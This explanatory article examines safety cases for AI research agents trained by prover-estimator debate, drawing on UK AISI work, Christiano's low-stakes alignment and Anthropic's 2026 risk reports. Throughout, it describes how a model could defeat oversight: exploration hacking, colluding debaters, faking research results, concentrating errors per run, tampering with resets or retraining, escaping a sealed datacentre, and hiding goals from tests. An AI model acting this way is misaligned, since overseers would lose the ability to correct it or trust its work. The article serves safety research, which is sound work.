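The increase varied between evaluations. Both groups of early copies broke their promise less often than before the fine-tuning, so the documents seem to have made honesty more salient whichever preferences they described. The results come from one run, and they don't measure how close any version was to the optimum. But they are what one would expect if further training favoured a general strategy of pleasing the grader. The late version would look honest to any grader it believed to reward honesty, so an honesty test could miss the problem if the model recognised it as a test.

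## What must a safety case add to an argument from the optimum?

A safety case must add evidence that training came near the optimum, that the system stays near it in use, and that its remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. For debate, it must also show that the judges are usually right. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute have sketched such a case in detail, but they don't think current techniques make it a strong argument. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports instead rest mainly on tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models.

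### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. Developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works there for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

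The agent's training uses prover-estimator debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. The table shows how much of each of the four main claims a theorem could support.

| Claim | What a theorem could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training reached an approximate equilibrium | Debaters with realistic computing power can play one | Training found it, and the debaters held nothing back |
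| The system rarely errs at such an equilibrium | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Examining every argument would give true answers, and small errors wouldn't change them |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | Little, for neural networks | Developers keep training the system on what it does |
| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Nothing about the setting itself | Security, and an analysis of how sabotage could happen |

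The theorem does not fully establish even its part of the first claim, because the bound on Bob's computing power is reassuring only if each step of the argument has few subclaims.

### Showing that the debaters held nothing back

A developer can see when more training stops raising the debaters' rewards, but this can happen short of the optimum if a model knows a better strategy and never tries it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model produces, so a model could keep a behaviour from becoming more common by avoiding it throughout training. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

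Suppose Bob knows a rebuttal that would expose one of Alice's lies, but uses it only once in a million debates. In 100,000 training debates, there is a 90% chance that he never uses it, in which case the learning curve looks the same as it would at an equilibrium. Collecting more samples can help when a model misses a good strategy by accident, but it may not help if the model is avoiding the strategy on purpose.

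Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward. They say nobody yet knows how to get one. One idea is to let a weaker, trusted model make many attempts at each debate, and check that the trained model finds strategies at least as good. Another is the earlier test of training Bob further against a frozen Alice, though Bob could hold back during the extra training too. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need new methods for inspecting a model's internals.

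A big advantage of an exploration guarantee is that the developer wouldn't have to define or detect scheming. If Bob deliberately overlooks a flaw to help Alice, he gives up reward, so evidence that he couldn't earn more is also evidence against collusion between them.

When UK AISI posted the sketch online, one commenter objected that it moves most of the alignment problem into this guarantee. For example, an AI might know a password that a person could check at once but that random exploration would never find. A guarantee that covered such secrets would mean the AI reveals anything it knows that people can verify. The commenter thought getting such a guarantee was almost as hard as aligning the AI.

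The sketch requires only an approximate equilibrium, but in deep debates the approximation must be very close. In the earlier three-level example, neither debater could forgo more than 0.000039 in average payoff. Bob would forgo more than twice that by withholding a rebuttal worth 1 in one debate out of 10,000. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so the developer might never know when they were good enough.

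### Training that continues in use

A system at equilibrium in training may behave differently in deployment, either because the questions are unfamiliar or because it behaved well only to get through training. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train it during deployment. The debaters argue about every action the agent takes, for instance whether it is the right next step, and developers retrain the agent every $k$ steps on the same reward as before. The agent then has no later period without training to wait for.

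As a further check on the finished paper, developers train a version of the model to assess papers, have it debate the paper several times, and use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a flaw 10% of the time, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 times. But if every debate misses the same kind of flaw, repeating them won't catch it.

Retraining corrects mistakes only after they happen, so this approach works only where the first few mistakes do little harm.

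### When an average error rate is enough

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters. Let $L$ be the most that one decision can change the total outcome, $k$ the delay before retraining takes a decision into account, and $T$ the number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

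$$L k \sqrt{T}.$$

The shortfall per decision then shrinks over time. With $k$ = 10, and ignoring the constant, it is $0.01L$ after a million decisions and $0.001L$ after 100 million. Buhl and colleagues add a term $L\varepsilon' T$ for errors that remain even at the approximate equilibrium. If $\varepsilon'$ is 1%, these errors can add as much as $0.01L$ to the shortfall per decision however long training continues, which is tolerable if $L$ is small.

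The square-root bound has been proved only for convex losses, which have no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them if the comparison is with the best model that training can find.

Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of its actions are bad, so a run has ten bad actions on average. The table shows the chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage to succeed.

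| Bad actions needed | Chance if errors are independent | Highest chance if the agent chooses when to err |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.33% | 50% |
| 30 | about 1 in 5 million | 33% |
| 100 | practically zero | 10% |

An error rate of 1% is low enough if sabotage takes 30 bad actions and the errors are random, but it makes catastrophe almost certain in every run if a single bad action is catastrophic. Keeping the chance of catastrophe below 1% per run would then require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

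In the last column, the average error rate is also 1%, but the agent concentrates its errors, for example by taking 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as it can, but they estimate the number of errors in a run from the average rate. *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025) acknowledges that learning theory usually treats failures as random, while in the worst case the model controls when they happen. A safety case therefore also needs a limit on the errors in each run, or evidence that the agent can't coordinate them.

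The datacentre may not be a low-stakes setting. The agent could do harm through false papers, malicious code hidden in its output, or escape, and the sketch works through only the first. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs, but the agent might interfere with the reset. In reply to a sceptical commenter, one of the sketch's authors called the low-stakes claim its weakest part. The author conceded that the sketch says too little about the chance that the agent will undermine the set-up by persuading people to change it or by tampering with the retraining.

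Set-ups can also fail through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

A system can still do harm when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still make things much worse if people couldn't understand the steps. Under the low-stakes assumption, developers have time to correct the system, but they still need an objective that accounts for the harm.

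In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying the same kind of training to candidate actions before the agent carries any out. They don't think this would completely repair the fourth claim.

### Are the judges right?

In the sketch, a model that simulates human judges decides the debates. The developer has to show that people judge well and that the model judges as they would. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest comparing human judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but say the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

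They also list weaknesses in the debates themselves. Alice could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Some true conclusions may depend on research experience that is hard to turn into an explicit argument. Most experiments on debate have used simple, shallow protocols, and many have used the same set of reading-comprehension questions.

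One commenter worried that debaters would confront judges with questions unlike any they had considered before. People handle such questions by slow philosophical reasoning, and they can settle on a wrong answer that is hard to talk them out of. One of the sketch's authors replied that a protocol could report uncertainty when a question goes beyond what human judgement can settle, much as the limits of Newtonian physics started to appear long before anyone had a better theory. The author acknowledged that people then couldn't use some of the AI's knowledge. This would be a serious disadvantage if competitors used less cautious systems.

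### Between testing and full verification

UK AISI's alignment team thinks arguments of this kind are worth pursuing despite these gaps. In the 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau compares three approaches. Tests can't cover every case in advance. A proof that a particular model behaves safely on every input would be ideal, but seems too hard. The "middle ground" is to prove that a training method has a safety property once it converges, and then to collect evidence that training did converge.

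This narrows the question for experiments. The developer has to show that the model isn't giving up much reward, rather than check every kind of behaviour. However, the exploration problem makes even that hard to show. UK AISI's research agenda says that the team is "currently far" from safety cases based on such guarantees. The team expects to combine the guarantees with behavioural tests and evidence from inside the model.

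### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

In an older post about safety cases, UK AISI said that most frontier developers were not using asymptotic or formal proofs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, doesn't rely on a theorem about an optimum either. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently, and gives three main reasons:

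- Models from Anthropic's current training process are unlikely to have such goals. Similar earlier models showed no serious warning signs in wide use, and researchers who deliberately tried to train subtly misaligned models found it difficult.
- Simulated scenarios, interpretability research and monitoring of real use found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these checks.

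Anthropic doesn't consider any one of these reasons sufficient. It also relies on security and monitoring to limit the harm from rarer kinds of misbehaviour.

The first reason includes an informal argument about training incentives, which is the closest the report comes to an argument from the optimum. Anthropic says its reinforcement learning tasks are too narrow to give much direct incentive to seek power. To check this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives, and none scored above 18.

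This is much weaker than the second premise of an argument from the optimum, which requires every optimal policy to be safe. If the tasks don't reward seeking power, a policy that doesn't seek it can be optimal, but so can a policy that seeks power only outside training. Anthropic claims only that dangerous goals are relatively unlikely, and uses the other evidence to support that claim.

Anthropic's August 2026 report makes eight claims about misalignment, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outside summary. The most important is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight undetected. This matters because much of the other evidence is that Anthropic looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it.

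Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that testing would reveal them 95% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 0.6%. If the model could hide its goals half the time, the chance would fall only to 5%.

Tests for sabotage have been mostly reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. In its August report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

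A safety case based on debate would depend less on catching a model misbehaving. But its exploration guarantee would have to hold even for a model that hides its abilities, so concealment is a problem for both approaches.
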